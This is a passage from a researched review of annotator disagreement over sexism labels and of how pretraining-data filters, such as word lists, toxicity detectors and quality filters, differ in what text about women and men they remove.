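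The log-odds is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the annotator answers "sexist". The traits were sex, age, ethnicity, education and region. According to the paper's summary, they account for 8 percent of the variance in labels, and the content of the tweets is the dominant factor.

The body of the paper attributes the 8 percent to demographic traits and residual error together, but the published numbers suggest that it is residual error alone. The estimated variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for languages. A model of this kind also assumes a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The total is 42.85, of which tweets account for 79 percent, individual annotators for 13 percent, languages for less than 1 percent and the residual for 8 percent. Demographic traits are not part of this total. The study does support the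 conclusion that tweets differ much more than annotators do, and that annotators differ considerably even after the model has allowed for their traits.

Annotators' sex and age had no significant effect in the model, but some other traits did. The odds of a "sexist" label were 0.63 times as high for annotators with only a high school education as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.06 times as high for annotators in Africa as for those in Europe. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators. Ethnicity and region probably overlap, and for a Black annotator living in Africa one effect raises the odds while the other lowers them, so neither is easy to interpret alone. In later work, Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant link between any single trait and membership of the three English groups.

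Other researchers have found clearer effects when they looked at annotators' beliefs. Almanea and Poesio built ArMIS, a dataset of 964 Arabic tweets, to study these effects. Its three annotators were a woman who described her religious beliefs as liberal, a woman who described hers as moderate and a man who described his as conservative. Each labelled every tweet for misogyny, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include sexism. Agreement (kappa) was 0.572 between the two women, 0.552 between the moderate woman and the conservative man, and 0.444 between the liberal woman and the conservative man. It was lowest between the two people whose beliefs were furthest apart, but those two also differed in sex.

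To separate the effects of belief and sex, Almanea and Poesio compared how many tweets each person labelled misogynistic. The liberal woman labelled 311, significantly fewer than the moderate woman's 448. The conservative man labelled 424, which was not significantly different from the moderate woman's total. The researchers took these results as a sign that belief matters more than sex. But despite their similar totals, the moderate woman and the conservative man disagreed on many individual tweets. Their kappa of 0.552 implies that they gave different labels to about 214 of the 964. With only one person for each belief, the comparison also can't separate the effect of being liberal from the liberal woman's individual labelling habits.

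Almanea and Poesio then asked 32 people to label 11 especially controversial tweets. Liberals labeled the tweets misogynistic 80 percent of the time, moderates 72 percent and conservatives 39 percent. Differences between men and women with the same beliefs were not significant. This is better evidence that beliefs matter, but the group included only five liberals and three conservatives, and all three conservatives were men. The statistical test also treated each person's 11 answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Liberals flagged the most tweets here, whereas the liberal woman had flagged the fewest in the main dataset.

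Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, studied 109 crowdworkers who labelled tweets for sexist and misogynistic hate speech. The workers' political leanings and sexist attitudes significantly affected how often they applied the label and how often they agreed with experts. Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe a study by Sap and colleagues (2022), in which conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

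These findings are compatible with the weak demographic results. EXIST's organisers recorded traits such as sex and age but not political or religious beliefs, and people of the same sex and age can hold very different beliefs. A difference between groups can also be real but much smaller than the differences within each group. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study by Salminen and colleagues (2018) in which crowdworkers from 50 countries rated how hateful comments were. Average ratings differed significantly between countries, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

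The mixed-effects model suggests another reason. It estimates that if a typical annotator has a 50 percent chance of calling a tweet sexist, an annotator one standard deviation more inclined than average to say "sexist" has about a 91 percent chance, and one equally disinclined has about a 9 percent chance. For a tweet one standard deviation further towards the sexist end, the chances are over 99 percent for the more inclined annotator and 97 percent for the less inclined one. The choice of annotator almost determines the label of the first tweet but barely affects the label of the second, so annotators look unimportant in an average over all tweets, while a study of 11 controversial tweets gives their beliefs as much influence as possible.

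### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

Two people can label the same text differently without disagreeing about sexism. One may have misread the text or clicked the wrong button, or the text may be ambiguous and each may have judged a different meaning. They disagree about sexism only when they understand the text the same way and still choose different labels, either because one has a lower threshold for calling something sexist or because they have different values.

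In Jiang and colleagues' trial, missing context caused most of the early disagreement about whether a comment was sexist. One comment said that "their" brains were smooth enough to skate on and that "they" must be a different species. An annotator labelled it not sexist because it didn't seem to be about women. The original post made clear that "they" were women, and the annotators then agreed that the comment was sexist. Another common cause of disagreement was unfamiliar slang, such as "marriage donkey", an insulting term for women who are exploited in marriage but content.

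A single agreement figure doesn't show which of these causes led annotators to disagree. *Scaling and Disagreements* reports that annotators agreed 77 percent of the time in both ArMIS and PDIS, a dataset for a different language task, but disagreed for different reasons in each. The paper uses ArMIS as its example of inherently subjective judgements.

Asking annotators to label the same text again, after enough time for them to forget their first answer, can help to separate the causes of disagreement. Suppose two annotators disagree on 20 percent of texts, and each contradicts their own earlier label on 6 percent. If these inconsistencies are random and equally common in both people, they would produce about 6 percent disagreement even if the annotators had identical standards. The remaining 14 points would come from stable differences between them. Some of the 6 percent could come from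 ambiguity, because a person may notice a different meaning on the second reading. Showing annotators the surrounding conversation, or asking what they took the text to mean, would help to tell ambiguity from carelessness.

The other method is to ask more people. *In Search of Ambiguity* explains that occasional independent mistakes tend to disappear in a majority vote, because several people rarely make the same mistake on the same text. A majority vote doesn't remove shared biases and can amplify them. If the public is evenly split over a text because people's values differ, a hundred annotators will estimate the split more precisely than six, but they won't remove it.

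When many people label the same texts, their answers can also help show whether they differ in thresholds or in values. If two annotators would rank the texts in the same order but draw the line in different places, the stricter one should flag everything the more lenient one flags. In ArMIS, the conservative man flagged 113 more tweets than the liberal woman, so a difference in threshold alone would produce 113 disagreements. Their kappa implies about 253, with roughly 183 tweets that only he flagged and 70 that only she did. Some of these may be mistakes, but the two probably also differed about which kinds of statement are misogynistic. A developer could not reconcile their labels just by making one of them stricter.

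### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

Hiring many annotators is expensive, so researchers have tried giving a language model a persona, which is an instruction to answer as a person of a given sex, age or background. If this worked, a developer could simulate a varied panel of annotators cheaply. Most tests use the EXIST data, so researchers can compare the model's answers with those of real people who have the same traits.

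Magnossão de Paula and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral and Qwen. Without a persona, all five models agreed more with women than with men. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a woman raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401 on Krippendorff's alpha, but also raised its agreement with men from 0.325 to 0.360. Telling it to answer as a man raised its agreement with men only to 0.336. Three of the five models agreed more with men when given the female persona than when given the male one. Age personas were no more dependable, since they always raised GPT-4's agreement with the matching age group and always lowered GPT-4o's.

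Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025), in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, tested more detailed personas on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. They compared the share of a model's answers that were "sexist" with the share of human annotators who gave that label. For Llama, the correlation with all six annotators was 0.59 without a persona, 0.56 with the best persona, which specified sex, age and country, and 0.41 with a persona that specified only sex. For Gemini, it was 0.61 without a persona, 0.62 with a persona that specified only sex, and lower with all the others.

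Both models predicted labels best without a persona, even the labels of a particular group, such as women or people over 45. Part of this advantage may come from the study's design, because the prediction without a persona averaged six answers per tweet, while the prediction for women, for example, averaged only three.

The 2025 study by Mohammadi and colleagues tested personas that combined sex, age, ethnicity, education and region on four models in English and Spanish. Accuracy against the majority label fell in six of the eight comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. This measure doesn't show whether a persona resembled the people it described.

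All of these models are small or outdated by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But a model that answered very differently as a man and as a woman would be reproducing a stereotype about annotators, because the real women and men in the EXIST data gave almost the same number of "sexist" labels.

Describing to a model how people label, instead of who they are, also has limits. In Mohammadi and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-4.1 mini without a persona called only 14 to 15 percent of the English tweets sexist, below the average for even the low group. When the researchers gave it a description of each of the three groups in turn, its F1 score against the groups' majority labels, averaged over the groups and both answers, rose from 0.60 to 0.63. When they instead trained a separate copy of the model on each group's labels, the score was about 0.80.

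## Turning divided judgements into one removal rule

A filter has to keep or delete a document even when the people who labelled it disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide*, by Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga, presents MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and a woman, labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist, using guidelines that covered benevolent sexism as well as open hostility. Kappa was 0.532, and the annotators split two to one on 34.1 percent of the comments.

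### Counting the votes

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between annotators is to set the number of "sexist" votes needed to delete a document. With three annotators, the threshold can be one, two or three votes, and these rules would delete very different shares of MuDAS.

| Votes needed for deletion | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62.2% | 49.6% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
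| Two (majority) | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 42.3% |
| Three (unanimity) | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% | 24.3% |

All three rules would delete far less on ordinary web pages, and these rates don't represent YouTube as a whole either. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos on subjects that provoke arguments about gender, such as divorce and women's dress. They then had a language model screen 77,603 comments and oversampled the ones it flagged, which made up 16.8 percent of the collection but 41.9 percent of the sample.

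Some of the split votes must be mistakes, but probably not most of them. When Bazaid and Zubiaga showed annotators 96 comments a second time, the annotators gave the same label 93.4 percent of the time on average. Two annotators picked at random disagreed on about 23 percent of comments. If annotators' changes to their own labels were random, they would account for only about 7 of those 23 percentage points.

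The number of annotators a developer hires also affects which texts a vote-counting rule removes. Suppose 20 percent of potential annotators would call a certain text sexist. The chance that at least one of three annotators does so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. With ten annotators, it is 89 percent. Hiring more people therefore makes a filter that requires one vote delete more, and a filter that requires a unanimous vote delete less. Stating the rule as a share of annotators is safer.

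The right share depends on which mistake is worse. If a developer treats the share *s* of "sexist" votes as the probability that a text is sexist, deleting it makes sense when

*s* × (cost of keeping a sexist text) > (1 − *s*) × (cost of deleting a harmless text).

With three annotators, a majority rule suits a developer who thinks keeping a sexist text is about as bad as deleting a harmless one. Deleting on a single vote makes sense only if keeping the sexist text is more than twice as bad, and requiring unanimity only if it is less than half as bad. Two developers could agree about every comment in MuDAS and still choose different rules because they weigh these errors differently. People who want a particular group to decide would dispute the formula's assumption that every annotator is equally likely to be right.

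### Training a detector on divided labels

Most developers train a detector on the majority label for each text and discard the individual votes. Training adjusts the detector to reduce a penalty called the loss. For a text with the majority label "sexist", the usual loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the text is sexist. This loss shrinks as *q* approaches 1, and it is the same whether the vote was three to nothing or two to one, so training pushes the detector towards certainty in both cases.

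Soft labels keep the vote share. If two of three annotators called a text sexist, the target is *s* = 2/3, and the loss is

−[*s* log *q* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)],

which is smallest when *q* equals *s*. For this text, an estimate of 0.90 has a loss of 0.84, and an estimate of 0.67 has a lower loss of 0.64. With the majority label, the order is reversed: the losses are 0.11 and 0.41.

Three votes give only a rough idea of what a larger group would say. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used photographs of everyday objects to compare soft labels with a method that picks one annotator's label at random each time an image is used in training. On average, the two methods minimise the same loss. When each image had only 5 to 50 labels, the random method came somewhat closer to the full range of human answers, but when all the labels were available, the two performed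 equally well. The result may not carry over to judging sexism, which is much more contentious than naming an object, but sexism datasets usually have even fewer labels per text.

Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead gave a detector one output for each annotator. A shared network processes the text, and a small layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. During training, the loss for a text is the sum of the losses for the annotators who labelled it. For a new text, the detector predicts every annotator's label. The developer can apply any voting rule to these predictions and change the rule later without retraining.

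Davani and colleagues tested a model that predicts each annotator's vote, using 27,665 Gab posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. The majority of the predicted votes matched the real majority label with an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for a detector trained on majority labels. Precision was higher (0.59 versus 0.50) and recall was lower (0.60 versus 0.69), so a filter built this way would delete fewer harmless posts but miss more hateful ones.

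A detector can't learn much about an annotator who labelled only a few texts. One solution is to pool annotators who label similarly, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this worked better than either majority labels or one output per person. But training by group can exaggerate the differences between groups. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their three groups of EXIST annotators, and tried a method that used only texts on which the groups disagreed. The model for the group least inclined to answer "sexist" then gave that answer for 1.5 percent of tweets instead of the target 21.5 percent, and the model for the most inclined group gave it for 95.3 percent instead of 63.5 percent. Adding texts on which the groups agreed fixed the problem.

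Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, went further and let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. They used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's identity and the groups they belong to.
2. Specify a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The composition can vary with the subject of the comment.
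3. Draw 100 juries that fit the description, and average the predicted ratings within each one.
4. Take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries, which on average reversed 13.6 percent of a standard detector's decisions, and these reversals tended to be on divisive comments. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard detector and 0.81 for a version that was given each person's sex, race and politics but not their identity. Predictions therefore improved with group information, but improved more with information about how the same person had rated other comments.

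### What the methods changed in MuDAS

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, soft labels and one output per annotator, using two small Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, as detectors. They did not test jury learning, and with three annotators per dialect there would have been few jurors to choose from.

The method made almost no difference to how well the detectors predicted the majority label. When Bazaid and Zubiaga tested each dialect separately, the average F1 was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods. The method did affect how close the predictions came to the annotators' actual vote shares. The table shows how much that gap changed, compared with training on majority labels, for detectors trained and tested on all three dialects together. A negative number means the predictions moved closer to the vote shares.

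| Method | Detector | Contested comments | Unanimous comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | MARBERT | −13 points | +5 points |
| Soft labels | AraBERT | −11 points | +4 points |
| One output per annotator | MARBERT | −4 points | no clear change |
| One output per annotator | AraBERT | no clear change | no clear change |

Soft labels seem to have pulled the predictions towards the middle of the scale, which helps when the annotators are divided but hurts when they agree. A developer who set a high threshold to delete only the clearest cases could then miss some comments that all three annotators had called sexist. Using one output per annotator gave less consistent results. In the separate tests on Saudi and Egyptian comments, this method moved predictions further from the votes on contested comments.

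Neither method reliably identified which comments people would disagree about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.67 at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, and a simple model based on word frequencies scored about 0.6. A developer who used either method to send only contested texts to human reviewers would therefore miss many of those texts.

Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the detectors trained on majority labels and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, had error rates of 30 to 45 percent on contested comments and 9 to 23 percent on unanimous ones. But an error on a contested comment is weaker evidence of a mistake, because one of the three annotators chose the same label as the detector.

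*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similar gap in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Detectors trained on either majority or soft labels were about 80 percent accurate on posts where annotators agreed and 58 percent where they didn't. A detector with one output per annotator scored 83 and 55 percent, but it was less confident when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive. The researchers conclude that better training can't solve the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels.

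Their evidence for this is incomplete, because they scored the contested posts against the majority label and averaged the annotators' predicted votes. A detector that correctly predicted a dissenting vote would get no credit. The gap may also matter less for filtering than for moderation. On 43 percent of the contested posts in their test set, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, and a filter that deletes both kinds would not need to distinguish them.

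### Similar scores, opposite errors

On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had an average F1 of 0.80 and AraBERT had 0.77, but as filters they would delete different kinds of text. GPT-5.6 Terra, which was given the annotators' definition and 24 examples, made about 270 errors. In about 206 of these, it labelled a comment sexist when the majority of annotators had not. The smaller detectors' errors were split more evenly between wrongful flags and misses.

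To find out why, Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both smaller detectors classified correctly. Thirty-five gave advice about religion or modesty, and 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. In one comment that none of the three annotators considered sexist, the commenter told another woman that "the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice".

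They also examined 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught but both smaller detectors missed. Twenty-one contained a sexist generalisation inside a longer comment, and 20 prescribed gender roles or expressed benevolent sexism, such as "the wife's duty is obedience and raising the children". All three annotators had called 35 of the 73 sexist, so many of these misses were not borderline cases. One person categorised all the errors but none of the correctly classified comments, so the counts don't show how often each system fails on religious advice or benevolent sexism in general.

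The definition in the prompt explains part of the overflagging. When Bazaid and Zubiaga replaced the annotators' definition with a gender-neutral one, wrongful flags rose from about 206 to 238, so most of them occurred even with the matching definition. GPT-5.6 Terra also agreed more often with the stricter annotators. It agreed 83 to 85 percent of the time with the two Moroccan annotators who called 53 to 54 percent of the test comments sexist, but only 73 percent of the time with the third, who called 35 percent sexist. A developer who chose this model as a detector would adopt a standard closer to that of the two stricter annotators, perhaps without realising it.

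### Instructions or opinions

A developer can also deal with disagreement before annotators vote, by deciding what to ask them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the developer writes detailed guidelines and asks annotators to apply them regardless of their own views. In descriptive annotation, the developer asks annotators for their own views, as in a survey.

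To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues split 60 people into three groups and gave them all the same 200 tweets from a hate speech dataset.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their opinions, which suggests that a sentence like the dictionary definition of sexism would leave them to rely on their own standards. The detailed guidelines produced much more agreement, but this doesn't show that the labels were better, because the annotators had all applied the same rule, which someone else might reject.

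Prescriptive annotation suits a filter because a filter has to apply one rule. Disagreement between annotators helps with quality control, since it points to a careless annotator or a gap in the guidelines. The rule is also written down, so critics can read and challenge it. However, guidelines can't cover every text, and their writers have to take a position on difficult cases such as religious advice and jokes. The public still disagrees about these cases, even though the labels no longer show disagreement.

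Descriptive annotation keeps that disagreement visible, but a "sexist" vote could be a sincere judgement or a mistake, and there is no agreed rule to check it against. Three annotators are also too few to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that accurately measuring opinion on each text would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They also argue that reducing such labels to a majority vote defeats the purpose of collecting them.

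Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave annotators detailed guidelines, with eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that are not sexist, but they also wanted to record how each community judges sexism. This makes it hard to tell whether an outvoted annotator misapplied the guidelines or expressed a view that the dataset was meant to capture. A developer could avoid this confusion by first surveying opinions on a small sample to find where people disagree, then writing guidelines that settle those cases openly.

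### Who should decide

Even with better models of disagreement, someone has to decide how many votes are enough to remove a document and whose votes count. If a detector predicted every vote in MuDAS perfectly, the developer could still delete 58, 42 or 24 percent of the comments, depending on how many votes it required, and would have no basis in the predictions for choosing among those figures. The votes would also still come from nine people aged 20 to 31.

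The developer is the obvious candidate to choose the rule, and usually does. A company that trains a model is responsible for it and can apply one published rule consistently. But a few employees would then be settling moral and religious disputes for users who never agreed to their views, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the views of marginalised people may be ignored if they have no part in writing the guidelines. Corpus filtering also gets less scrutiny than social media moderation, because people can notice and complain when their posts are removed, but the author of a web page left out of a training corpus will probably never know. Developers could answer that users are free to choose a model with a different filter, but this is realistic only if developers publish their rules and the available models really differ.

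A representative panel would have a better claim to speak for the public, but the public may share the prejudice that the filter is supposed to remove. If most people in a country believe that wives should obey their husbands, a representative panel will vote to keep pages that say so. The developer must also decide which public to represent, since a single corpus contains text from many countries. Panels would also be expensive, because they must be large and the developer needs labels for thousands of texts. Even a panel of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when opinion on a text is evenly divided. It would be more practical for a panel to vote on the written guidelines and a few hundred difficult examples, and for trained annotators to apply the results.

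Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the people a text targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because they would suffer the harm and are likely to have relevant experience. A majority vote can override their opinion if they are a small part of the annotator pool. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts which group a text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. Using information about annotators reduced the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. Survey answers about people's views and experiences of online content helped as much as demographic details, so a developer could ask annotators about relevant experience instead of inferring it from their identity.

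The argument is weaker for sexism in general than for hatred of a small minority, because women would make up about half of any representative panel. It is stronger for texts about particular groups of women, such as Muslim or Black women, whom other annotators could easily outvote.

But women disagree with one another about sexism, as the two women who labelled ArMIS did. A panel of women would therefore still need a voting rule, and a developer could largely determine the outcome by choosing which women to include. In the comment about the hijab, for example, the author writes as a Muslim woman to another Muslim woman, and a filter that deleted the comment to protect women would delete one of their own opinions.

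Giving targeted people this role also requires them to read abuse aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues, who support recruiting such annotators, say that developers should at least pay them properly, warn them about the content, let them opt in and provide mental health support. They also caution against assuming that one annotator can speak for a whole community.

The developer selects the group that decides and remains responsible for the result. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use a jury to avoid taking a position and then escape blame for the verdicts. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders test how other juries would have decided. For a pretraining corpus, the developer would also need to publish the guidelines, the voting rule and a sample of documents just above and below the threshold, because outsiders can't judge a filter without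 seeing what it deletes.

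## What existing filters delete, and whose text is lost

C4 is one of the few corpora for which outsiders can see what a filter deleted. Its makers removed every page that contained a word from a fixed list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published copies of the corpus made with and without that filter.

| Version of the corpus | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
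| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every step except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After every step, including the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 30 million documents, or 8 percent of those left after the other steps. These documents contained 21 percent of the tokens because they were much longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the documents that were kept. Longer documents were more likely to be removed because a single match was enough.

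### The C4 word list

According to Dodge and colleagues, the list was originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, not with sexism or language models in mind. A false match does little harm there, because the search engine can suggest something else, but in C4 it removes a whole page.

To find out what the list had removed, the researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. This sorting is rough and doesn't show how many of the documents were sexist, but it suggests that the list deleted a lot of text that nobody had meant to target.

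Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to match the list than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" documents to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was offensive or sexual text that the list was meant to remove, but a large minority was deleted by mistake.

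Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42 percent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English. These rates are uncertain because a model trained on tweets may partly detect informal writing of any kind. The first two categories were also tiny before filtering. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the filtered corpus, and removing 42 percent of so little text matters more than it would for a common dialect.

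The researchers recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora. They argue that text can be hateful without containing a listed word, and that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and where.

### Sexual words and sexist text

The C4 list consists largely of sexual words, and sexual text is not the same as sexist text. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition of sexism ends with "on the basis of sex", and "sex" is on the list, so C4's rule would delete any page that quoted the definition. It would also delete pages about sex education, sex discrimination and sex trafficking. It would keep a page that said "Women should be cherished and protected by men" or "Men are better leaders than women", as long as the page contained no word on the list.

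Filters based on word lists are especially likely to delete text about women's lives by mistake. A health page about contraception has to mention sex. A woman describing an assault may need to say what the man did to her and what he called her, and a feminist critic may quote the insults or describe the pornography she objects to. A page advising wives to obey their husbands needs no sexual words or insults, so a filter can keep it while deleting complaints about sexism.

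Editing the list can't solve this problem. Removing "sex" would keep many health and legal pages but let more pornography through. Adding words that often appear in polite sexism, such as "wife" or "emotional", would delete an enormous amount of harmless text.

Many listed words also have more than one meaning. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports many uses of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal.

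Lists that target hatred instead of obscenity have similar trouble. One such list, refined by researchers from a database called Hatebase, focuses on racist and misogynistic terms. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it on pages from Common Crawl, its five most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". "Married to" appears in many ordinary biographies, and a history of slavery can hardly avoid the word "slave".

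### Toxicity detectors

A detector can classify a whole sentence or passage, so in principle it can tell a slur from a remark about a dog. Google has used the Perspective API on pretraining corpora. The Allen Institute for AI filtered its Dolma corpus with fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier, after training it on labelled comments. The Pile's developers used a tool called profanity-check on their corpus. All three detect toxicity or profanity rather than sexism specifically.

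Perspective has been the most influential filter. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, 29 of which used it to filter training data. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes it, defines toxicity as rude or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. A calm essay arguing that women are unsuited to politics might not meet that definition.

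Several of the problems that Hartmann and colleagues describe matter for filtering:

- Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which is less than a hundred words, and its published documentation didn't mention this. A developer who submitted whole web pages would have been judging them by their opening lines.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Two developers who used the same threshold at different times could therefore have deleted very different text.
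- Scores varied between languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Perspective's errors also resemble those of a word list. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it too often flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs, and missed implicit hatred that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise.

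A detector can also fail on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. For *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), Jansen, Tong and colleagues trained detectors on tweets labelled for hate speech and cyberbullying. Two of them reached average F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.89 on other tweets from the same collection. The same two detectors classified 79 and 75 percent of the documents in a gigabyte of ordinary web text as harmful, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

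Jansen and colleagues then trained one of the detectors on adult web pages and harmless documents, but it still flagged 65 percent. They got a more plausible result, at most about 1 percent, by training a small language model only on adult pages and flagging any page the model predicted well. Because this method finds pages that resemble pornography, it would be little use against a polite essay about women's proper place.

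Arnett and colleagues came closer to building a sexism filter for pretraining. While working with old books and newspapers, they found that an existing toxicity detector gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and to harmless passages containing words such as "fear" and "army". Their own detector, Celadon, scores a text from 0 to 3 on each of five scales, one of which covers bias based on gender and sexuality, including sexism, homophobia and sexual harassment. A text that mentions a stereotype objectively should score 0, one that implies a biased belief should score 1, and one that openly promotes hatred should score 3.

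This scheme addresses both main weaknesses of word lists, since it separates mentioning a stereotype from endorsing it and includes implied bias. There is less evidence that Celadon applies the scheme correctly. Its training labels came from a language model, Llama 3.1, and the researchers had people annotate only 15 passages as a baseline for checking those labels. For the texts Celadon flagged, they proposed keeping mildly toxic ones with a content warning and having a model rewrite the worst, rather than deleting them all.

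### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how differently these filters affect text about women and men. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. Software found mentions of people by name on these pages and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people that recorded each person's gender and origin. The average sample contained 128,025 such mentions.

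The researchers then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions each removed. They used a threshold of 0.8 for Perspective and profanity-check. In the table, "post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
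| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText detector | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

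The C4 list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. The gap was proportionally larger for profanity-check and Dolma's detector, and very small for Perspective.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and detectors systematically make women less visible in training data. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends on the measure. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering. The C4 list, which removed the most text of the five filters aimed at harmful language, would reduce that to about 21.2 percent. Most of the imbalance between women and men was already on the web. The effect on particular subjects could be much larger than this average.

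The occupations of the people mentioned help explain the gap. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Among post-colonial women, "model" was one of the five occupations removed most often, but it wasn't among the five most common either. For men, the occupations removed most often were nearly the same as the most common ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from pages about pornography, and the researchers acknowledge that removing such pages isn't necessarily bad.

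The word "dick" was one of the C4 list's most frequent matches, and it may have made the gap look smaller. Every sentence in the test mentioned a named person, so some of the matched sentences were probably about men called Dick.

The detectors often flagged different sentences as toxic. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's detector 2,649. The other two also flagged most of the sentences that Perspective did, but profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of those that Dolma's detector did. Profanity-check and Dolma's detector both flagged about a quarter of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. A developer who switches from one to the other therefore deletes mostly different sentences, even though both tools are supposed to remove toxic text.

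Quality filters had the opposite effect on gender, removing more mentions of men. The filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit would raise women's share of mentions from 21.5 to about 24.7 percent, a much larger change than any other filter produced. The study doesn't explain why.

The quality filters didn't remove much of the text that the word lists and detectors had flagged, either. The Reddit-based filter kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and more than 90 percent of the flagged ones. Flagged text was more likely to be kept than other text. This is stronger evidence than Luccioni and Viviano's that good writing and harmless writing are different things. Some newer quality filters might do better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that selecting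 pages for their educational content also tends to lower toxicity.

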